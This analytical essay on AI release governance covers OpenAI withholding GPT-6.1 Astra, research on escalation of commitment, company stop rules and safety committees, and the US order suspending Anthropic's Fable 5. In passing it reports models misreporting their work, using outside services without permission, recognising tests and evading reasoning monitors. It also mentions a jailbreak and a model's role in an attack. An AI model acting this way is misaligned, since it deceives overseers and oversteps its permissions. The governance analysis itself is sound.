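Beaumont's story doesn't report what GPT-6.1 Astra cost. The version number and the short gap after GPT-6 Astra suggest that OpenAI may have reused the same pre-trained model and added more post-training, as it did for the GPT-4o updates. If so, this version cost far less than a full training run, and abandoning it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI could write off a very large sum. If the model needed its own pre-training, the loss could have been hundreds of millions of dollars. The decision is better evidence about organizational momentum than about sunk costs, because the launch plan existed either way.

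The story also doesn't say whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has run alignment tests that can block a model before wide internal use. GPT-6.1 Astra either passed those tests and failed later ones, or never reached most employees. If it passed, the earlier tests missed a problem serious enough to stop a launch.

OpenAI has gone further with at least one other model. Fortune reported that an unreleased model, which the company hasn't named publicly, played a key role in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI later deactivated it. Deactivation also ends the risk inside the company, where a withheld model that can do long tasks unaided could still help build its successors.

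### What GPT-6.2 adds

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, and OpenAI charged 20% less per token for it.

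Those comparisons leave out the withheld version, so they don't show how the two models are related. OpenAI could have repaired GPT-6.1 Astra and given it a new number, trained a different version from the same base, or started again. If it repaired the model, the "cancellation" was a delay of two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October it would have launched. If it started again, it discarded a finished model but already had a better one on the way. Either case would have made stopping easier than it looked in September.

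GPT-6.2 Astra was probably already well advanced when OpenAI paused training. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that its testers first had access on October 26, four weeks after the decision to withhold GPT-6.1. OpenAI must therefore have either lifted the pause within about five weeks or done most of the work on GPT-6.2 beforehand.

SecureBio's testing also shows that even a little time before launch can be enough to find and fix a problem. With the separate software that screens for biological risks switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with the full safeguards that customers would get had refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after it got access and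 four days before the launch. It had eight days with GPT-5.5.

GPT-6.2 Astra has a milder version of the inaccurate reporting that helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. The new Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at getting past software that monitors its written reasoning.

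So a model could be worse than its predecessor in some respect and still launch. Perhaps the decline was small this time. OpenAI may also have been more willing to accept it because the model was otherwise safe, or because about two and a half months had passed without a new top model. In September, OpenAI publicly named the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short but didn't say how far short a model must fall to be withheld.

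### Why stopping was possible

Waiting was much cheaper for OpenAI because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. It was still the company's best performer on October 26, according to *GPT-6.1 Terra makes a strong case for being OpenAI's best bang* (Schenck, 2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-6 Astra earned a margin of $150 million a month and GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised this to $180 million. In the 47 days between October 1 and the arrival of GPT-6.2 Astra, a company with nothing else to sell would have lost about $280 million, while OpenAI would have lost only the extra $30 million a month, or about $47 million.

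In the earlier example, a company that bore 10% of the loss saved $100 million by waiting. Such a company would launch if it had nothing else to sell, but would wait if its older model was still on sale. OpenAI still had an older model on sale, much like the large drug firms that could drop a weak candidate because they had others.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra still had commercial costs. On October 26 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which was even cheaper. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* puts it level with GPT-6 Astra on the same test of professional work at a tenth of the price per token, so OpenAI's smaller models were giving customers less reason to pay for its largest one. TMTPost quotes a commenter who wanted something stronger than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and thought nobody cared whether a model was faster or cheaper. That is one customer's complaint, but it came on the day Anthropic published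 its prospectus for investors.

Having an older model on sale can't fully explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also had one in April 2025, when a delay would have done it little harm, yet it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

The evidence was partly what had changed. In 2025 testers sensed that something was off but the quantitative results supported launching, whereas in 2026 researchers had poor results on alignment tests and a direct comparison with a model already in use. The older model served as a comparison group, a little like the patients in Pfizer's trial who didn't take torcetrapib. That avoided a problem OpenAI had with GPT-6 Astra, when it had to decide whether safeguards were "sufficient" without publishing a standard for the word. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had also promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons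 to block a launch, and these were roughly the faults it cited in September.

I would not lean too hard on the comparison with a medical trial, though.

An older model is a weaker baseline than a drug trial's control group because it shows only what the company has already accepted. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra was "pretty misaligned," and he argues that if models are getting better at recognizing tests, unchanged scores mean that developers are losing ground. A comparison also catches only the misbehavior that testers can see. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because testers saw its deception, and a model that hid the same tendency during tests could have passed.

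Recent incidents gave OpenAI another reason to stop. A week earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites, and GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to use outside services without permission was similar. If customers had reported such behavior after launch, OpenAI would have had to explain why it released a model it knew to be worse in this respect. In terms of the release inequality, the incidents probably raised the share of any harm that OpenAI expected to bear.

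Political attention added to the pressure to withhold the model. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and launching a model with these test results soon after the White House meeting would have been awkward. The timing can't show that politics decided the matter, since the researchers' concerns were reason enough. But if political attention was decisive, the company might launch a model with the same test results when Washington is paying less attention.

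It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's safety staff had become more powerful. Jain explained the decision in public, and her researchers' concerns prevailed. But OpenAI had reorganized its testing work only in August, and a chief executive who already wanted to slow down would have been inclined to agree with her. A disagreement between them would be a better test of her authority.

The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI had both a clear result and an easy alternative. The incidents and the politics made a launch riskier for OpenAI, but the GPT-4o update suggests that an easy alternative isn't enough when the metrics favor release.

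### A decision for the company alone

OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, and the company decided what to do about them. The case arguably shows only that a company can stop when it wants to. If OpenAI's leaders had decided to launch, Jain's staff could not have appealed to any outside body with the power to block the release, and the public would have learned only what the company chose to disclose about the two faults.

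After withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI is just as free to release it later, use it internally or set a lower bar for another model. Its rivals have no duty to follow its example, and they had already differed in August. Axios reported then that Anthropic had insisted, days before OpenAI paused some of its work, that its own safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

Publicity alone doesn't seem to explain the announcement. It did show investors that OpenAI had a more capable model, and it made the company look responsible on the eve of a meeting with the president. But OpenAI sells agents that businesses trust to act on their behalf, and its head of safety systems had just told a national newspaper that its newest one overstepped its permissions and misreported its work. OpenAI had not yet launched the model, so it could have kept quiet about it.

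## Company rules that could make stopping easier

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it had clear test results and an older model still earning money. A company won't always have both, so its managers might want to agree beforehand on rules that make stopping easier. Researchers have tested several remedies for escalation, and some work on experienced executives, though none works completely.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

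*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared six ways of getting people to put less money into a losing project after bad news. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix) summarizes the results.

| What the researchers told the decision-maker | Did it reduce further investment? |
|---|---|
| List the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No |
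| Set minimum targets, and change course if the project misses them | Yes |
| There is little need to justify the first choice | Yes |
| Your decisions are a reliable sign of your ability | No |
| We will judge you on how you reach the decision | Yes |
| We will judge you on how well your first investment turns out | No, people invested more |

Two later experiments weaken the evidence for judging people on how they decide. Other researchers first repeated that part of the original study as closely as they could, then ran a stronger version with more participants. Neither experiment found any effect from either kind of judgment.

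Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) came closer to an AI company's situation in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, because they tested five remedies on senior executives deciding whether to withdraw a failing new product. Stressing the uncertainty, showing what else the money could do, and having executives write their own stop rule at launch didn't help much. Having a new person decide whether to stop worked best, followed closely by a stop rule that the researchers had written.

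In *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006), 27 of 41 executives in the control condition withdrew the product, so about a third kept it. In the other conditions, between 45% and 100% kept it. All 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information would have withdrawn it. Even the best remedy therefore seems to have left nearly half the executives backing a product they should have dropped.

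Simonson and Staw found that it helped when people set their own targets. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin found that it did little, and some of the executives in their study ignored the rule they had written. For a finished model I would give the second study more weight, since its executives were deciding about a product launch.

### The limits of a new decision-maker

A company may persist with a project even after handing the decision to someone who didn't approve it. LILCO replaced both its chairman and its president in 1984, and their successors still tried to open Shoreham. Biyalogorsky and colleagues' experiment suggests another reason why this can happen.

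In one experiment, 142 MBA students and midlevel managers read a case about a company considering a $2.5 million investment in a new truck valve. Some participants made the launch decision and were told that success would put them on the fast track to senior management. The others only gave anonymous estimates to a boss, who made the decision, and in the scenario they then worked on a different project for two years. All participants then learned that the valve's market share was far below forecast because of a production fault that nobody could correct, and that selling the equipment would bring in more than continuing.

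Of the 130 people in the analysis, 68 (52%) continued. People who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how each person rated the product's prospects after the bad news. People who had started out optimistic rated the same disappointing figures more favorably and gave less weight to whichever factor had fallen short.

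The same thing could happen with a safety test. Suppose a reviewer thinks the model's safeguards are 90% likely to be adequate, then sees a result that is four times as likely if they are inadequate. The odds that they are adequate fall from 9:1 to 9:4, or 69%. A reviewer who has heard for a year how good the model is may treat the result as only twice as likely, which gives odds of 9:2, or 82%. If the company requires 75% for release, the first reviewer holds the model and the second ships it, even if neither helped approve the training run.

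Other tests of changing who is responsible have had mixed results. Dunegan, a management researcher, tried it in a working organization and found only conditional support. The mixed 2022 result in FORRT's catalogue also came from such a test. *Vicarious entrapment* cites experiments since 1976 in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation, but the paper is mainly about newcomers who take on a predecessor's commitment.

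Bringing in a new decision-maker can also create problems earlier in a project. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which people requesting funding understated their costs more when a different superior would later decide whether to continue. In an AI company, a team that knows a separate panel will decide on release has more reason to promise quick, cheap safeguards when it requests the training budget. The company could discourage this by recording those promises and showing them to the panel.

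### Six rules for a finished model

Before training starts, someone outside the project can write a **stop rule** that says which test result will block release. For the company with the hospital problem, the rule might be that the model can't go on general sale while it breaks into more than 2 of 50 imitation hospital networks with its safeguards on. If the late test finds that it breaks into 9, the rule blocks the sale without anyone having to estimate the expected harm, which is the number a hopeful manager can most easily understate.

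According to Ziosi and colleagues, standard risk management calls for an organization to set its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyzes the risks. OpenAI hadn't done so for Critical models when it needed a standard for GPT-6 Astra. But nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so some tests will turn out to be too easy or irrelevant. A company can handle this by letting staff tighten the rule at any time but loosen it only for the next model.

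*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stop rule in which the developer publishes in advance which reviews must be complete before it takes the next step. The rule doesn't depend on guessing a score. If it had required the UK institute's full analysis, it would have held GPT-6 Astra back for at least another 25 days.

**Separate decision-makers.** The people who decide on release shouldn't be the ones who approved the training run. Biyalogorsky and colleagues would go further and choose people with no prior beliefs about the project. An AI company would struggle to find such people on its own staff, but it could at least pick the panel late, keep its members out of planning meetings for the model, and show them the test results before the revenue forecast.

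A company could require a written safety argument that someone must approve. Pala and colleagues found some evidence that setting out the reasoning helps. Students in their experiment played directors who had backed a failing supermarket strategy. After the bad news, students with no help invested €624,000 on average, while those given a diagram of how the important factors affect one another invested €433,000. A plain list of the same factors reduced investment almost as much, and the overall difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Better information did little to help Boulding, Morgan and Staelin's executives, so a written argument is probably most useful to an approver who can reject it.

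Whoever approves a model also has to understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that under time pressure, and with AI tools writing many of the documents, a safety case no longer proves that anybody understands the system. They want decision-makers to sign a statement that their understanding is sufficient for the particular decision, and to show that they can explain the safety case's argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The statement would also list what the signer doesn't understand and whether that matters.

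Barrett and colleagues' method treats a feeling of unease as a lead for finding flaws in an argument. Under it, the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off could have recorded that concern without first devising a test for sycophancy. Barrett and colleagues have applied the method only to a fictional robotics company and to the argument of a book about AI risk, and they haven't yet tried their tests on a real decision-maker.

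Companies could stop tying pay and promotion to the launch date. Given the failed replications, changing how a company judges its managers might do less than Simonson and Staw hoped, but the rule still makes financial sense because someone whose bonus depends on a September launch will want to launch in September. Shares are harder to deal with than bonuses. Senior staff at AI companies own shares, and a launch can move the share price whatever their contracts say, so the people who decide on release would have to hold very little stock.

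Stopping a project can also hurt a manager's reputation. In one set of experiments, onlookers entrusted 29% more money to people who had stuck with a failing course of action than to people who had abandoned one. A company that wants managers to report bad news could promise the head of a canceled model an equally good next job.

**The company sets no launch date until the test results are in.** In a study of information technology projects cited by Biyalogorsky and colleagues, the best explanation for escalation was a "completion effect," in which finishing the project replaces earning money from it as the goal. A public date gives everyone a deadline to work toward, as OpenAI's launch event did with GPT-4o. Partners and sales staff find it harder to plan without dates, but a company can sign contracts that promise a model within a set period after approval.

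**The budget could allow for delay.** In the earlier example, a two-month fix costs $300 million in lost margin. If the plan approved before training counts revenue only from the later release date, the company still loses that money, but no manager misses a target because of the fix. Money alone isn't enough to make a company stop. Among the small drug firms, those with ample cash pushed the most weak drugs into Phase II.

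In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) question whether a company needs a new decision-maker when it has set up a project as a real option, an investment that buys the right, but not the obligation, to continue later. A company that approved a training run on those terms would budget for a model it may never sell.

### Who can say no at OpenAI and Anthropic

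Neither company has all six rules, but both have given particular people a role in release decisions.

| | Who chooses it | What it sees | Power over a release | Known to have blocked one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company | Briefings from company leaders on tests of major models | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Its chair wouldn't say |
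| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees choose their successors | Risk Reports and reviews | Indirect, except in one case | None known |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | The full test evidence | Must approve, with the chief executive | None known |

OpenAI's board created its committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

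OpenAI's safety committee gained a stronger position in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the company to reorganize as a public benefit corporation. In return, OpenAI agreed that the committee would stay with the nonprofit and could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds permitted it. The committee could therefore halt a release like the flattering GPT-4o update, which crossed no threshold. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. On safety questions, those directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits.

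This is the strongest formal power to stop a release at either company. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when OpenAI made the agreements, and the committee depends on company leaders for much of its information. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it made certain fixes. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra ten months later, it credited its own researchers, so it is unclear whether the committee took part.

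Anthropic's trustees are more independent but have less direct power. The directors they elect could dismiss a chief executive who insisted on a dangerous launch, but that is a slow and drastic way to stop a model due out in three weeks. The trustees have a more immediate say only over the Risk Reports in which Anthropic goes ahead partly because of its rivals.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is much closer to the decision, since each Risk Report normally needs his approval. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He understood the models and could get the chief executive's attention. But he was also a senior leader of the research that produced them, and a co-founder's wealth rises with the share price. He was more like Staw's students who had chosen the failing division than the ones who had inherited it.

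### A recent test of authority

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging arrangements like these by looking for four things in a company's explanation of who can say no: a named person who is responsible for the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested. An honest statement that nobody has yet used or tested a stop also counts.

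By that standard, OpenAI's committee meets the requirement for a date, but its members share the decision, and Kolter's reply to the Associated Press doesn't satisfy the last requirement. Anthropic's officer comes closer to meeting the requirement for a named person. Neither company is known to publish how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the most revealing number. OpenAI's best evidence is its dated decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, which a senior employee explained in public.

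They also write that, as far as they can see, no laboratory has described who outside the company can stop anything. That is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because its committee legally belongs to a separate nonprofit. But the two boards shared many directors, so the separation may not matter much in practice.

The test has weaknesses. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, and the authors acknowledge that none of the theories they draw on shows that their measures will work. Naming one person as responsible for a release can also backfire. The authors cite the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A release officer who expects blame for every bad outcome could similarly refuse models that would do more good than harm. The authors would therefore judge the officer on whether they disclosed the evidence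 and answered warnings in writing, regardless of how the release turned out.

They also show the risk of powers that exist only on paper. The Swiss financial regulator had broad authority over the bank Credit Suisse and expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. If a committee has never halted a release, the company may be careful, or the committee may be failing to use its power, as the regulator did. Outsiders can't tell which because of confidentiality.

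### Protection for staff who object

These bodies can act only on problems that somebody reports. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

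Anthropic's 2024 policy let staff report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. Staff could take reports about the officer himself to the board. Anthropic also said it wouldn't use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. But the reporting process was for breaches of the policy, and testers who have doubts about a model, as some did about the GPT-4o update, have no breach to report.

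Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without punishment, as an example of how people could act on doubts. They would also keep the names of people who challenge a decision out of the public record, and have the challenge come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through.

An AI company could give each tester the right to hold a launch for three days while others look into the concern. If the new model earned a margin of $150 million a month and the company had nothing else to sell, a hold would cost about $15 million. If an older model already earned most of that and the new one added only $30 million a month, a hold would cost about $3 million. Some holds would be false alarms, and testers might become reluctant to use them after a few. At $3 million each, it would take about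 20 false alarms to cost as much as a single two-month delay.

### A company can rewrite its own rules

A company that writes a rule can also change it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in 2026. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework less than a year after an insider alleged that GPT-4o had scored too high in that category. Some executives have ignored their own stop rules without changing them.

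Anthropic's trust is open to the same objection. In 2023 the company said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, so they could take those powers away. This was a sensible precaution, since nobody had tried such an arrangement before and it might have gone wrong.

A company can make its rules slow to change. If a loosened rule takes effect only 90 days after the company announces it, a manager whose model needs a two-month repair gains nothing by loosening the rule, because the repair will be finished first. This works less well when the repair would take a year. A board could also abolish the waiting period, but it would have to do so openly and for the sake of one launch.

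An outsider can also have a say in changes to a company's rules. Under the 2025 agreements, OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance, so it can't quietly dissolve its safety committee the week before a launch. The notice requirement doesn't let the attorney general veto a change, but the attorney general also oversees the charity that controls OpenAI.

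Rules can help even when the company can break them. In Boulding, Morgan and Staelin's experiment, a predetermined rule reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. People who doubted the flattering GPT-4o update had to prove their case. A rule that blocks release by default instead requires the people who want to launch to prove theirs. Some of them will still get the rule changed, but those who were only following the schedule probably won't try.

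Changing a rule is sometimes justified, and Karnofsky's complaint about Anthropic's old policy may have been a good reason to change it. An unbreakable rule based on a bad test could hold back a harmless model for months and lead people to write weaker rules next time.

These rules would not restrain leaders who have decided to launch and control the votes. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose putting the power to stop in a contract with an outside supervisor, but they concede that a laboratory facing a stop "worth years of work" could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work abroad. They expect durable oversight to require a law.

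## Outside bodies that can stop a finished model

A government doesn't have to meet a launch date or recoup the cost of a training run, so it might stop a model that the developer's own managers would approve. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models three days after launch, on evidence that looks weak, and let them return 18 days later.

### The order against Fable 5

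On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and repairing software flaws. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

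Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 on a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Bessent. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

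At about 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' source at the company. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring all foreign nationals from the two models unless the company obtained a license. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale.

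Accounts of that day differ. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Senior officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. These accounts are compatible because Anthropic thought the finding was trivial and said so, and officials took that as a refusal.

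### What the evidence supported

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws and that all eight models it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

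Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who had read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. She said the researchers had asked what anyone defending a network would ask.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call," as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing center, makes such assessments. But Anthropic says researchers at that center tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how the center's work could have supported an order against the old ones.

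Officials may have been more worried about China than about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that the administration had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable launched. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) cautions that the claim about China rests on anonymous sources. If that claim is right, the jailbreak prompted the order but was not the main reason for it, which would explain why Anthropic failed to persuade officials by arguing that the jailbreak was minor.

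### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license for specific exports.

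Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why both are a poor fit for the order. The regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Inside the United States, a company "exports" to a foreigner when it releases technology or source code to them. Fable's users receive its answers, not its weights or code. Commerce has also treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules.

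The department's best reply is that a model's answers can leak the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But engineers can also reconstruct source code, with great effort, from the compiled programs that companies sell, and the rules don't count handing a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

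A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had already complied within five hours, even though Commerce's legal case was weak. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic had filed paperwork to list its shares. An outside body may not need firm legal authority to stop a company that can't risk a legal fight.

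### How access returned, and the cost

On June 26 the government let certain US organizations use Mythos again. It lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

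Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter interrupts harmless coding work more often than the old one did, so customers still face some disruption.

Nobody has published what the shutdown cost Anthropic. At the invented margin of $150 million a month, 18 days without sales would cost $90 million. If older models earned most of that and Fable added only $30 million a month, the loss would be $18 million. The larger threat was to the share listing. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated during the ban that a bad outcome would leave Anthropic worth about $627 billion after 90 days. When the ban ended, it raised that figure toward $720 billion and kept its median forecast near $1.1 trillion. Anthropic's listing went ahead in November, but the company warned investors that government actions could cost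 it revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Officials had no reason to care what Anthropic had spent on training, but they faced pressures of their own. The Next Web notes that several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear that foreign rivals would gain ground while a leading American model sat idle. This is commentary, but the fear about rivals resembles Bessent's later argument that the United States can't pause because China won't.

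### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

Ten days before the order, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary federal review. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

The Fable order made this less voluntary. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime." Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. Altman wrote that the company didn't consider this process quite optimal. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies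 now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal."

The review can't formally prevent a release. Since June, though, a developer that skips it runs a serious risk of receiving its own letter from Commerce. An export control restricts only foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, and a developer that checked its users' nationality could keep selling at home. A letter also wouldn't help once the weights had been published.

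### What the standing laws can do

The European Union has set up this power more deliberately. Under its AI Act, a company needs no permission to launch a general-purpose model, but makers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can test a model, demand changes, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

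The EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a stop rule. Its safety chapter commits a company to go ahead with a model only if it has judged the serious risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. But the company makes that judgment itself, and officials normally receive its reasoning at about the time of launch, which leaves them little chance to act beforehand. The Act also exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, so a withheld model that only employees use may fall largely outside it.

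California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is about disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects staff who report dangers. The duty to follow the framework gives a company's promises some legal force, but the company can loosen them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a rule to launch a model next week and publish its reasons after the launch.

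The New York legislature's original RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025 dropped that ban. It follows California's approach and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

| Power | Can it prevent a release? | Penalty for breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|
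| US export-control letter | Yes, within hours, on a doubtful legal basis | Criminal and civil penalties |
| US federal review | Not formally | None, but an export-control letter may follow |
| EU AI Act | No approval needed, but the Commission can require withdrawal | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
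| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

State fines are tiny next to the revenue from a launch. A model that earns $150 million a month makes $1 million in about five hours. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, would be roughly $2 billion for Anthropic, whose revenue is about $68 billion a year at the pace of its third quarter of 2026. A company weighing a two-month delay that costs $300 million should wait if it sees more than about a 15% chance of that fine. The fine would deter the company only if its managers believed the Commission would impose it.

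### Reviewers with deadlines

An outside reviewer can also come under pressure to finish. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to decide most applications within a fixed number of months. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

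The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the last-minute approvals as for other drugs, and the odds of later receiving the FDA's most severe warning label were 4.4 times as high. These estimates are very uncertain because few drugs have such problems. The 95% range for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, the central estimate would imply that about 10% of last-minute approvals were, with a range from under 3% to about 36%. FDA staff also disputed some of the data.

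Rushing is the more natural explanation for the pattern, although the study can't show what any particular reviewer was thinking. Difficult drugs might take longest to review and also cause the most trouble, which would produce the same pattern without rushing. But difficult drugs should also turn up among those approved after the deadline, which were in the comparison group.

None of those reviewers had money in the drugs, but everybody could see them miss a deadline, while only they could see an unanswered question about side effects. A government team with 30 days to examine a model would be in a similar position, particularly if the developer had already told customers when the review would end. Shoreham's reviewers had the opposite fault. One compromise is a short deadline that the reviewer can extend once by naming the unfinished test in writing, so that others can see the open question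 as well as the date.

### What an outside veto can get wrong

The June order took Mythos, Anthropic's strongest defensive tool, away from at least some Glasswing partners for two weeks. They had been using it to repair software, and they lost it because officials feared what attackers might do with its sibling model, Fable. Companies that had built Fable into their own systems also faced interruptions, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals don't care about export rules. But any attackers who had been using Fable lost it too, so whether the order did more harm than good depends on how much Fable could have helped them. Anthropic says it offers attackers nothing unique, and if that is right, the order prevented very little.

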